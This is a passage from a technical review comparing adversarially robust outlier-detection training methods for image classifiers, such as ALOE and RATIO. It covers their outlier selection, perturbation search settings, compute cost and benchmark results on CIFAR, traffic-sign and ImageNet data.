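| $q=0.25$ | 52.4% | 24.9% | 40.4% |
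| $q=0.5$ | 59.7% | 22.4% | 38.7% |
| $q=0.75$ (easiest quarter) | 66.2% | 21.9% | 62.7% |
| Random | not reported | 44.3% | 70.3% |

The house-number results fit the explanation well. Tiny Images contains almost nothing that resembles a house number, so there is no reason to skip the hardest outliers, and they are by far the most useful. On both CIFAR datasets, the hardest quarter does poorly, as expected if it contains unlabelled inliers. With ImageNet-RC, which has fewer such images, $q=0$ was best on all three datasets.

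The CIFAR-10 column is harder to explain. Training on the easiest quarter of outliers gave an FPR95 of 21.9%, about as good as the best setting and half the rate from drawing outliers at random, although the easiest images should be the least informative. Chen and colleagues trained each network only once, so chance may account for part of this. Selecting outliers cannot replace computing perturbations for them. When the team kept the selection but left all outliers unperturbed, the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 under attack was 99.9%.

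They also give a theoretical reason for selecting outliers close to the boundary. Suppose the inliers form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. The detector has to estimate the centre of the cloud, and the precision it needs depends on the gap $\gamma$ between inliers and outliers, measured in standard deviations. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs about $d/\gamma^2$ inliers if it trains on inliers alone, but only about $d/\gamma^4$ if it also trains on outliers close to the boundary. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma^2 = 10$, this reduces the number of inliers needed from about 1,000 to about 100.

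Outliers far from the boundary do not help, because a badly placed ball excludes them just as well as a good one. If they make up most of the auxiliary data, the detector has to filter them out first. In its general form, the theorem requires a number of auxiliary outliers that grows exponentially with $\gamma^4$. In this example $\gamma^4$ is 100, so no real collection would be large enough. The requirement becomes moderate only if the useful outliers surround the inliers evenly.

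### When the test outliers look different

A detector trained on a fixed collection of outliers may fail on outliers that look different. Mirzaei and colleagues tested this by changing only ALOE's training outliers, from Tiny ImageNet to house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise, all of which are less similar to CIFAR photographs. The network became much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, particularly under attack.

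They explain the effect with a small model, which is easiest to follow on a line. Inliers have mean 0, test outliers have mean $a$ and training outliers have mean $m$, all with standard deviation 1. The best threshold for separating the inliers from the training outliers is halfway between them, at $m/2$. If an attacker can shift each point by $\epsilon$, the error rates are

$$\text{false alarms: } 1-\Phi\Big(\frac{m}{2}-\epsilon\Big), \qquad \text{missed outliers: } 1-\Phi\Big(a-\frac{m}{2}-\epsilon\Big),$$

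where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take $a = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. If the training outliers also have mean 4, the threshold is 2 and both error rates are 6.7%. If they have mean 6, the threshold moves to 3. False alarms fall to 0.6%, but the detector now misses 31% of the test outliers, because distant training outliers have left it with too large a region of acceptance.

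The variety of the training outliers matters as well as their distance from the inliers. A second theorem shows that if the training outliers all lie in one direction from the inliers, the detector accepts test outliers in the opposite direction. Training outliers spread over all directions would prevent this.

Li and colleagues found similar limits without perturbations. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with TIN-597 as the outlier set. This improved detection on most of their test sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. They also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional outlier class. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. ALOE and RATIO use far more than two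 outlier classes in training, so this experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how severe it is for them.

Training a network to be uncertain on a broader set of outliers can also make it uncertain about unusual inliers. Li and colleagues report that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on images that showed a CIFAR-10 class in an altered form.

RODEO replaces the fixed collection with generated images. It first looks for words close to the name of each inlier class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds negative descriptions such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to an inlier image and uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to steer the result towards one of these words or descriptions. A filter discards images that still look too much like the original class. The remaining outliers keep much of the inliers' appearance.

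To compare outlier sources, Mirzaei and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on each. They usually treated one class as inliers and the others as outliers. The table gives the AUROC under a combined attack of 1,000 PGD steps, with a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the digits and 2/255 for the medical images.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head CT scans | Chest X-rays |
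|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.2% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 69.3% | 42.8% | 1.3% | 23.4% |
| RODEO's generated images | 70.2% | 94.6% | 68.6% | 58.3% |

On CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as images generated for the purpose, but they did much worse on digits and medical scans, which they do not resemble. Results also depended on how the images were made. Mirzaei and colleagues tried three other generation methods and a mixture of ImageNet pictures with inliers, and none exceeded 38% on CIFAR-10.

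The objection is therefore strongest for specialised inliers that no large collection of images resembles. For small photographs of everyday things, a broad set of photographs covers many of the likely outliers and sometimes helps detect quite different ones. Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen this with emojis, and RATIO, trained on Tiny Images, rejects even perturbed random noise almost perfectly.

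### How the two methods search for perturbations

Once a batch is ready, the search for harmful perturbations must be fast because it runs for every image in every epoch. ALOE and RATIO use different search settings, and the RATIO settings are for CIFAR-10.

| Setting | ALOE | RATIO |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers and outliers per batch | 64 and 128 | 128 and 128 |
| Search loss for inliers | cross-entropy with the label | logit margin |
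| Search loss for outliers | cross-entropy with uniform | cross-entropy with uniform |
| Step size | 1/255 per colour value | 0.1 in $\ell_2$ length |
| Steps for inliers | $\lfloor 255\epsilon + 1 \rfloor$ | 7 |
| Steps for outliers | $\lfloor 255\epsilon + 1 \rfloor$ | 20 to 40 |

ALOE starts from a random perturbation within the radius. Its formula gives two steps for a radius of 1/255, five for 4/255 and nine for 8/255, one more than a colour value needs to get from its original level to the edge of its allowed range. But a random start can put the value at the opposite edge. Two steps are enough to cross the whole range when the radius is 1/255, but crossing it at 8/255 would take sixteen. With nine steps, a value that starts 8 levels below the original can end at most 1 level above it. As the radius grows, the search can therefore cover a smaller share of the range.

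For inliers, RATIO's search maximises the logit margin

$$\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta),$$

the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. This is a surprising choice, since the training loss is the cross-entropy. Augustin and colleagues found that, with so few steps, maximising the margin led to a higher cross-entropy than maximising the cross-entropy itself. They don't say why. One likely reason is that the cross-entropy gradient pushes towards all wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin concentrates on the most promising one. The search returns the perturbation with the highest loss along its path, which may not be the last one, and the weight update still uses the cross-entropy.

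RATIO starts training with 20 steps per search for outliers. Augustin and colleagues say they add five steps at each drop in the learning rate and finish with 40. However, their schedule has only three drops, at epochs 100, 150 and 200 of 220, so the count would end at 35.

The outlier search needs more steps because its radius is larger, 1.0 compared with 0.25 or 0.5 for inliers. Leaving momentum aside, steps of length 0.1 need at least ten moves in a straight line to cover that distance, and seven would reach only 0.7, leaving the outer part of the ball unsearched. The path is also rarely straight, because the gradient changes as the image moves, and the search can still improve by moving along the edge after reaching it. Longer steps would reach the edge sooner, but the gradient is only accurate near the current image, so a long step can easily go in the wrong direction.

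To save computation on Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues used only ten steps of length 1 to perturb each outlier. The outlier radius is 7, so a straight path reaches the edge after seven steps, leaving three to improve the perturbation.

They also used the 7-step search to guard against overfitting, a common problem in adversarial training. They measured accuracy on perturbed test images during training and used it to decide when to stop. Using the test set to make this decision can make the reported accuracy slightly too high, though they note that RATIO, unlike standard adversarial training, was most robust at the end of training anyway.

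### Why ACET was hard to train

ACET, which has the same outlier loss as RATIO but uses clean inliers, shows what can happen when the search is too weak. Augustin and colleagues noticed that 20 steps were often too few to come close to the maximum, and that the network gradually became less robust during training. In adversarial training generally, the loss can fall because the network has become robust or because the search no longer finds the perturbations that still work, and the weight update does not distinguish between the two.

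Increasing the number of steps to 40 did not solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 (a standard network with 50 layers) repeatedly had an average confidence close to 0.1 on the test images after training, meaning its predictions were nearly uniform. A smaller ResNet-18 with a shorter schedule trained properly. On CIFAR-100, neither network became robust on outliers, even after several runs with different search schedules and image augmentations, so Augustin and colleagues left ACET out of that comparison. RATIO trained without such problems on both datasets.

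They suggest that adversarial training on the inliers stabilises the process. The comparison supports this, since perturbing the inliers is the main difference between the two methods, but they did not investigate how it does so. A network that gives uniform predictions everywhere has the lowest possible outlier loss under either method, so the existence of that solution cannot explain why only ACET reached it. Perhaps training on perturbed inliers makes the network's output change more smoothly, which would also keep the gradients useful for the outlier search, but no experiment has tested this.

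The choice of outlier images probably matters too. Hein and colleagues trained the original ACET on noise. Augustin and colleagues consider training on Tiny Images much harder. They did obtain ACET networks that resisted outlier attacks on house numbers, which are easy to tell from Tiny Images, and on Restricted ImageNet.

In the ATOM experiments, Chen and colleagues did train ACET on CIFAR-100, and the network classified 74.4% of test images correctly, close to the 75.1% of an ordinary network. With Tiny Images as outliers it was hardly robust, and an outlier attack with 100 steps and five restarts reduced its AUROC to 48.8%. With ImageNet-RC it reached the 91.5% mentioned above, but under a weaker attack of 40 steps. Their version left half of the outliers clean and used a different norm and network, so we can't tell which change helped. But their results show that the failure on CIFAR-100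 is not inherent in ACET's objective.

### The cost of training

The search for perturbations takes most of the compute in training, which can be measured in forward-backward passes. In each pass, the network processes an image and computes a gradient. Ordinary training needs one pass per inlier. Adversarial training needs one pass per search step for each image it perturbs, plus one pass for every inlier and outlier in the batch to update the weights.

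ALOE with a radius of 1/255 needs two search passes and one update pass per image. A batch of 64 inliers and 128 outliers therefore takes $192 \times 3 = 576$ passes, nine times the 64 of ordinary training on the same inliers. At the start of training, a RATIO batch takes $128 \times 8$ passes for inliers and $128 \times 21$ for outliers. The total is 3,712, which is 29 times the 128 passes of ordinary training.

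| Method | Passes per inlier | Passes per outlier | Outliers per inlier | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, ALOE's batch sizes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ALOE, radius 1/255 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| ALOE, radius 4/255 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Standard adversarial training, RATIO's settings | 8 | none | 0 | 8 |
| RATIO, 20 outlier steps | 8 | 21 | 1 | 29 |
| RATIO, 40 outlier steps | 8 | 41 | 1 | 49 |

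If the number of steps rises from 20 to 35 over the 220 epochs, RATIO takes about 34 times as much computation as ordinary training on average. Outliers account for two thirds of ALOE's computation and, at the start of training, almost three quarters of RATIO's. Reducing the number of outlier steps would save the most computation, but experience with ACET suggests that this can be risky.

Actual training times can differ from these counts by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. On a single graphics card, Chen and colleagues measured about 2.5 hours for ordinary training, 5 for outlier exposure, 17 for ACET and 21 for ATOM. Outlier exposure therefore took twice as long as ordinary training, while the count gives a ratio of 3. ACET took 6.8 times as long, while the count gives 4.5 because their version perturbed only half of the outliers and used five steps. ALOE used the same type of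 network and card, so its training on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1/255 probably takes between 15 and 35 hours.

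## What the ALOE and RATIO experiments found

ALOE and RATIO both made outlier detectors far more robust than outlier exposure did, but the two papers tested them against different attacks. Chen and colleagues measured ALOE's AUROC with both inliers and outliers perturbed, while Augustin and colleagues perturbed only the outliers when they measured RATIO's, so the RATIO results do not cover false alarms caused by attacks on inliers. Both sets of experiments date from 2020, and the final version of the ALOE paper appeared in 2022.

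### ALOE under a combined attack

Chen and colleagues used three sets of inliers: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. Their classifier was a 100-layer DenseNet, a network whose layers take input from several earlier layers. They tested each detector on six sets of outliers and averaged the results. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers were house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes. For the traffic-sign network, CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the house numbers.

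The attack perturbed every test image with ten PGD steps and a radius of 1/255, the same radius as in training. Chen and colleagues trained each network only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with plain confidence as the score.

| Method | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, clean | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.6% | 10.3% | 51.7% | 100.0% |
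| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 100.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.2% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 98.4% |
| AOE | 97.8% | 78.4% | 10.5% | 88.9% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 5.5% | 54.0% |

Standard adversarial training uses no outliers, yet its AUROC under attack was 41.6 points higher than that of outlier exposure. On clean images it was 11.3 points lower. ALOE did well both under attack and on clean images, where its AUROC was only 0.2 points below that of outlier exposure.

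Perturbing the inliers raised the AUROC of outlier exposure under attack from 25.1% to 78.4%, and perturbing the outliers as well raised it to 91.3%. Whichever defence is added first has more room for improvement, so the larger first gain does not show that perturbing inliers matters four times as much. Chen and colleagues did not test the opposite order, which would have required an ACET network.

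ALOE's AUROC is 91.3%, but when the threshold accepts 95% of the attacked inliers, the detector still accepts 54% of the attacked outliers. A small group of inliers probably loses so much confidence under attack that the threshold has to be very low to accept them. The robust detection error at this threshold is 29.5%, the average of the 5% false alarm rate and the 54% miss rate. At the best threshold it is 14.2%, so a user who could tolerate more false alarms would catch many more outliers.

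Both of these thresholds depend on the attacked images. In practice, someone would more likely set the threshold in advance, using clean inliers. Clean inliers have higher confidence, so that threshold would be higher, and ALOE would miss fewer than 54% of the attacked outliers but reject more than 5% of the attacked inliers. Chen and colleagues do not report these rates.

### Where the gain of 58.4 points comes from

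The abstract of the ALOE paper reports an AUROC improvement of 58.4% on CIFAR-10. The figure is in percentage points, and it compares ALOE with outlier exposure when both use ODIN instead of plain confidence. ODIN is an earlier detection score that divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\max_k f_k(x) - \bar f(x)}{K\,T}$$

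Here $\bar f(x)$ is the average logit, and the approximation holds for large $T$. Chen and colleagues set $T = 1000$, so ODIN in effect ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the average.

This can reverse the ranking of two images. Suppose one image has logits of 10 and 8 for two classes and 0 for the other eight, while another has a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. Plain confidence is 88% for the first image and 94% for the second. But the largest logit exceeds the average by 8.2 in the first image and by 4.5 in the second, so ODIN ranks the first image higher.

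ODIN also moves each colour value in the image slightly before scoring it, in the direction that raises the score. On CIFAR-10, it moved each value by 0.0014, about a third of the attack radius.

With ODIN, the AUROC under attack was 34.3% for outlier exposure and 92.7% for ALOE, a difference of 58.4 points. With plain confidence, the difference was 66.1 points. The choice of baseline affects the size of the gap more than the choice of score does, because outlier exposure includes no defence against small perturbations. ALOE led the existing method of standard adversarial training by 24.5 points and AOE by 12.9.

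Adding ODIN improved ALOE's result by only 1.4 points, and this gain is uncertain. The paper's attack algorithm uses the network's ordinary softmax output and does not account for the change that ODIN makes to the image. An attack on the complete ODIN score might do more damage.

### Traffic signs and CIFAR-100

The same experiment gave much better results on traffic signs and much worse ones on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC with plain confidence.

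| Method | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 98.7% | 94.8% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| AOE | 99.9% | 98.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| ALOE | 99.8% | 99.0% | 83.7% | 61.2% |

Traffic signs look so different from the test outliers that outlier exposure alone still had an AUROC of 96.1% under attack. ALOE's advantage is clearer in the FPR95, which was 25.9% for outlier exposure and 0.7% for ALOE.

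On CIFAR-100, ALOE had the highest AUROC under attack, but the detector was barely usable. At the threshold that accepts 95% of attacked inliers, it also accepted 92% of attacked outliers. At the best threshold, its robust detection error was 40.1%, not far below the maximum of 50%. The reported gain of 46.6 points on CIFAR-100 is again the difference between two versions that use ODIN, one scoring 66.6% and the other 20.0%.

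Detection results probably differ between datasets partly because the network keeps the correct label under attack more often on some datasets than on others. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues perturbed images to change their predicted labels, using the same radius of 1/255. ALOE still correctly classified 94.6% of traffic signs, 84.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 56.0% of CIFAR-100 images, which is the same order as for detection. On the other 44% of CIFAR-100 images, the worst-case loss is too high to guarantee a confidence above 0.50.

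CIFAR-100 also had the largest drop in accuracy on clean test images, from 75.3% with ordinary training to 71.6% with ALOE. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.3% to 98.9% on traffic signs.

### RATIO when the attack perturbs only outliers

Augustin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and the smaller ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. For comparison, they trained networks with the other methods using the same hyperparameters as for RATIO, except that they had to use a ResNet-18 for ACET on CIFAR-10.

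Their attack was AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Three use gradients, and each ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so it can find harmful perturbations even if the gradients are misleading. It queried the network up to 5,000 times per image.

The experiments measured two kinds of robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of inliers that keep the correct label under a label attack with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. Worst-case AUROC measures how well the detector separates clean inliers from perturbed outliers. The perturbation radius is 1, and the reported value is averaged over several outlier sets. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. RATIO and standard adversarial training both used an inlier radius of 0.25 in training.

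| Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, clean | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

RATIO was the most robust in both tests. Its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than that of ordinary training, and its clean AUROC was 1.5 points lower than that of outlier exposure. The network's average confidence on clean outliers was 34% with RATIO, compared with 62% with ordinary training and 55% with standard adversarial training.

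Most of RATIO's resistance to the outlier attack comes from the perturbed outliers. Adding them to standard adversarial training raised the worst-case AUROC from 42.0% to 84.3%. Adding perturbed inliers to ACET raised it by only 2.4 points, which could be due to the difference in network size.

RATIO also did better than two networks that other researchers had trained. JEM-0, a classifier that also learns to generate images, had a worst-case AUROC of 14.6%, although earlier work had presented it as a model that does not confidently classify nonsensical images. The other network, which used standard adversarial training at a radius of 0.5, reached 48.5%.

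The results on the other three datasets are similar in some respects. For Restricted ImageNet, whose images are much larger, the radius was 1.75 for inlier training, 3.5 for the label attack, and 7 for the outlier attack.

| Inliers | Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, clean | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Ordinary training | 97.3% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
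| | Outlier exposure | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 18.2% |
| | ACET | 97.8% | 28.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| | Standard adversarial training | 96.7% | 63.0% | 97.0% | 48.3% |
| | RATIO | 96.8% | 64.8% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 81.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.4% |
| | Outlier exposure | 81.4% | 0.0% | 91.9% | 14.6% |
| | Standard adversarial training | 75.8% | 37.3% | 79.4% | 24.8% |
| | RATIO | 74.4% | 42.4% | 86.9% | 54.5% |
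| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary training | 96.6% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| | Outlier exposure | 97.2% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 1.8% |
| | ACET | 96.2% | 6.2% | 97.7% | 87.5% |
| | Standard adversarial training | 95.5% | 36.7% | 86.5% | 16.3% |
| | RATIO | 95.5% | 43.0% | 97.8% | 90.6% |

RATIO had the highest worst-case AUROC on every dataset, and ACET was close behind wherever it could be trained. CIFAR-100 was by far the hardest dataset, as it was for ALOE. RATIO's worst-case AUROC there was only a few points above chance, and its accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with ordinary training.

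### What the two evaluations measure

ALOE's 91.3% and RATIO's 84.3% on CIFAR-10 do not show which method is better, because the tests differ in almost every respect.

| | ALOE | RATIO |
|---|---|---|
| Images perturbed for the attacked AUROC | inliers and outliers | outliers only |
| Norm and radius | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | $\ell_2$, 1 |
| Attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
| Network | DenseNet | ResNet-50 |

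RATIO's test attacks outliers much more strongly than ALOE's. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and ALOE's test can change each by at most 1/255, so the $\ell_2$ length of its perturbations is at most $\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 0.22$. RATIO's radius of 1 includes all of these perturbations and many larger ones. ALOE's test is stronger on inliers, because RATIO's leaves them clean when it measures detection.

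The omission matters because worst-case AUROC uses only the clean confidence of inliers. Suppose two networks give an average inlier a confidence of 0.95 and react the same way to perturbed outliers, but an attack on the inlier lowers its confidence to 0.80 in the first network and 0.15 in the second. They would have the same worst-case AUROC, although the second would produce far more false alarms under attack.

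The worst-case AUROC test leaves out attacks on inliers, which may favor ACET because it does not defend against them. The small gap between ACET and RATIO on this test therefore does not show that training on perturbed inliers, which is meant to resist such attacks, is of little use to a detector.

Robust accuracy measures how often a model labels perturbed inliers correctly. An image can keep its label while the model loses most of its confidence in it, so we can't tell from RATIO's robust accuracy of 70.5% how many of those images a detector would still accept.

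Neither paper compares the joint objective with ACET under an inlier attack or a combined attack. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) made a related comparison with a classifier that uses a separate binary model for each class. For one class's model, adding perturbed inliers to training on perturbed outliers raised the AUROC under attack and lowered it on clean images. One would expect this trade-off, but the result comes from a single class and a different objective.

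### Why outlier training might make labels more robust

Augustin and colleagues found that the outlier term also made the class labels more robust, although it directly trains the model only to have low confidence on outliers. Compared with standard adversarial training at the same inlier radius, RATIO raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, 5.1 on CIFAR-100, 6.3 on Restricted ImageNet and 1.8 on house numbers. With twice the inlier radius, the gains were smaller, between 0.3 and 2.9 points.

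On CIFAR-10, RATIO gave a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than standard adversarial training. With an inlier radius of 0.25, RATIO had a robust accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 70.4% for standard adversarial training with a radius of 0.5. Its accuracy on clean images was 2.7 percentage points higher.

The paper offers two explanations. The first is that training on perturbed outliers leads the network to ignore spurious features, which affect its prediction but have nothing to do with the class. An outlier contains no known class, so any perturbation that makes the network confident must rely on these features. If the network stops responding to them in outliers, it may also stop responding to them in inliers.

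ACET's robust accuracy of 52.3% on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. But ACET reached 28.8% on house numbers and only 6.2% on Restricted ImageNet, so perturbed outliers cannot generally replace perturbed inliers.

The images produced by large perturbations also fit this explanation. Augustin and colleagues started with a photograph to which an ordinary network assigned a probability of 63% for car and 36% for ship. Perturbations of length 0.5 could raise either probability to 100% while adding only fine noise. With RATIO, confidence usually became high only after visible features of the class had appeared.

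The second explanation is that RATIO trains on more images. Adversarial training tends to overfit, meaning that robustness on the training images keeps improving while robustness on new images declines. The inlier and outlier loss terms train the model to make different predictions, but both train it to keep its prediction the same throughout a ball around each image. The outliers may therefore act as extra training data for stability, which would explain why RATIO, unlike standard adversarial training, was still at its most robust when training ended.

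The comparison between RATIO and standard adversarial training is confounded because RATIO used twice as many images per update, millions of additional photographs and several times as much computation. A fair test would give the network with standard training the same images or the same amount of computation.

### Results that help separate the explanations

Chen and colleagues' experiments include AOE as a useful control. It uses the same number of outliers as ALOE but does not perturb them. The table gives accuracy under a label attack with a radius of 1/255.

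| Inliers | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | AOE | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 88.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.4% | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

Adding clean outliers to adversarial training made classification less robust on all three datasets, so extra images alone do not explain RATIO's gain. Perturbing those outliers recovered most of the lost robustness on CIFAR-10 and more than made up for it on CIFAR-100. But ALOE was more robust than standard adversarial training only on CIFAR-100, and that 1.4-point difference could be due to chance because it comes from a single run. Training on perturbed outliers therefore does not always bring the benefit that Augustin and colleagues found.

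The radii may be part of the reason. RATIO perturbed outliers four times as far as inliers, while ALOE used the same radius for both. RATIO's gains also shrank when the inlier radius doubled but the outlier radius stayed the same. The inlier radius of 0.25 was smaller than the label attack's 0.5, so the larger outlier perturbations may have made the network stable at distances the inlier term did not cover. Neither paper tested this by changing only the outlier radius.

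Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, directly studied the effect on labels. Their method, OAT, uses the same objective as ALOE and RATIO, and they call RATIO "practically identical" to it. They kept the total batch size and the number of updates fixed, so a network trained with outliers saw only half as many inliers. That network therefore got no extra computation, but it still saw a wider variety of images.

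The table gives their accuracy under label attacks with a radius of about 8/255. The ImageNet subset has ten classes, and images from the other 990 classes served as outliers.

| Inliers | PGD, inliers only | PGD, with outliers | AutoAttack, inliers only | AutoAttack, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 56.8% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.7% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet subset | 48.8% | 59.0% | 48.3% | 53.8% |

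The gain remained on all three datasets but was much smaller under AutoAttack, falling from 6.9 points to 1.7 on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues also found a gain of only 1.6 points under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which compares logits instead of maximising the cross-entropy. When they gave the outliers more weight, robustness to PGD rose and robustness to CW fell. Part of the apparent benefit is therefore resistance to one kind of attack. RATIO's gains are less open to this objection because Augustin and colleagues measured them with AutoAttack.

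The gain could also come from inliers hidden among the outliers, since Tiny Images contains many unlabelled ships and cats. Lee and colleagues tried outliers that have little in common with CIFAR-10: house numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* and pictures of fashion products. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to between 53.3% and 53.9% under a 20-step PGD attack, and from 51.1% to between 51.7% and 52.2% under a 20-step CW attack. Outliers evidently do not have to show the inlier classes to help, though the gains under the CW attack were small.

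They explain the effect with a simple model that develops the idea of spurious features. Each inlier has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one robust feature with mean $y$, and many non-robust features with mean $\eta y$. An outlier's robust feature has mean 0 because the outlier belongs to neither class. Its non-robust features have mean $\eta q$, where $q$ is an unknown sign, so they misleadingly resemble those of an inlier.

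A linear classifier trains to give both classes equal probability on outliers, while an attacker shifts each non-robust feature by a further $s$ in the direction of $q$. If the weight $w_1$ of the robust feature is positive, the expected gradients of the outlier loss are approximately

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} \approx \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} \approx \frac{\eta+s}{2} \quad \text{for each non-robust feature } k.$$

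Training lowers each weight in proportion to its gradient. With $\eta = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, the gradient is 0.25 for the robust weight and 0.75 for the non-robust weights, so the non-robust weights shrink three times as fast. The robust weight also shrinks, so the inlier term must still maintain it.

The model does not explain some results. If $s = 0$, the formula predicts that clean outliers shrink the non-robust weights and leave the robust one unchanged. That should make labels more robust, but AOE's labels were less robust than those of standard adversarial training. The model also fixes the features and changes only their weights, while a real network learns both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how well a given set of outliers will work before trying it.

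Other work supports the idea that extra images help even when they come from a different source. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification for broad classes of distributions and classifiers. It also derived bounds on how far unlabelled data from a shifted domain can make up the difference. In some settings, such data help more than unlabelled data from the original domain. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a larger dataset of the same kind) and house numbers, they also substantially improved robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

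Augustin and colleagues' two explanations are therefore compatible, and both have some support. The comparison of AOE with ALOE favours the first, since the two methods use the same number of images and differ only in the perturbations. But no experiment has repeated RATIO's own comparison with equal data and computation, so it is unknown how much of its gain comes from ignoring spurious features.

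### RATIO's place on RobustBench

In 2020, RATIO with an inlier radius of 0.5 set a record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ attacks with a radius of 0.5. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of robust classifiers that includes this test. In May 2026, its collection of downloadable models, which is somewhat smaller than the full leaderboard, had 21 entries for the test, and three of them were RATIO networks.

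| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best model, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 8 | RATIO, WideResNet-34-10, "extra" version | 94.0% | 78.8% |
| 10 | RATIO, WideResNet-34-10 | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| 16 | RATIO, ResNet-50 | 91.1% | 72.9% |
| 17 | Standard adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 69.2% |

RATIO's best network is now 6.2 points behind the leader, a much larger network that trained on images from a diffusion model. A ResNet-18 that also trained on generated images reached 76.2%, more than RATIO's larger ResNet-50, so network size alone does not explain why newer methods have overtaken RATIO. Additional images that resemble the inliers may therefore improve label robustness more than outliers do. The ranking covers only attacks on the label, so it does not show whether the newer networks would also reject perturbed outliers.

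## Weighting the inlier and outlier losses

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the outlier term counts relative to the inlier term. Augustin and colleagues interpret it as the ratio of outliers to inliers that one expects at test time. Suppose a fraction $p_i$ of test images are inliers and a fraction $p_o$ are outliers, with average losses $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$. The expected loss on a test image is then

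$$p_i L_{\text{in}} + p_o L_{\text{out}} = p_i\Big(L_{\text{in}} + \frac{p_o}{p_i} L_{\text{out}}\Big).$$

The factor $p_i$ in front does not affect which network weights are best, and the expression in brackets is the joint objective with $\lambda = p_o/p_i$. Training with $\lambda = 1$ therefore prepares the network for equal numbers of inliers and outliers, and $\lambda = 0.5$ prepares it for one outlier for every two inliers.

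This reading assumes that a unit of loss does the same harm on an outlier as on an inlier. If a missed outlier is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the same reasoning would suggest a $\lambda$ about ten times as large.

### The ideal prediction on clean images

Without perturbations, the best prediction can be worked out for each image separately. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the probability densities of inliers and auxiliary outliers at the image $x$, and let $p(y|x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ if $x$ is an inlier. If the network predicts the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$, the image contributes

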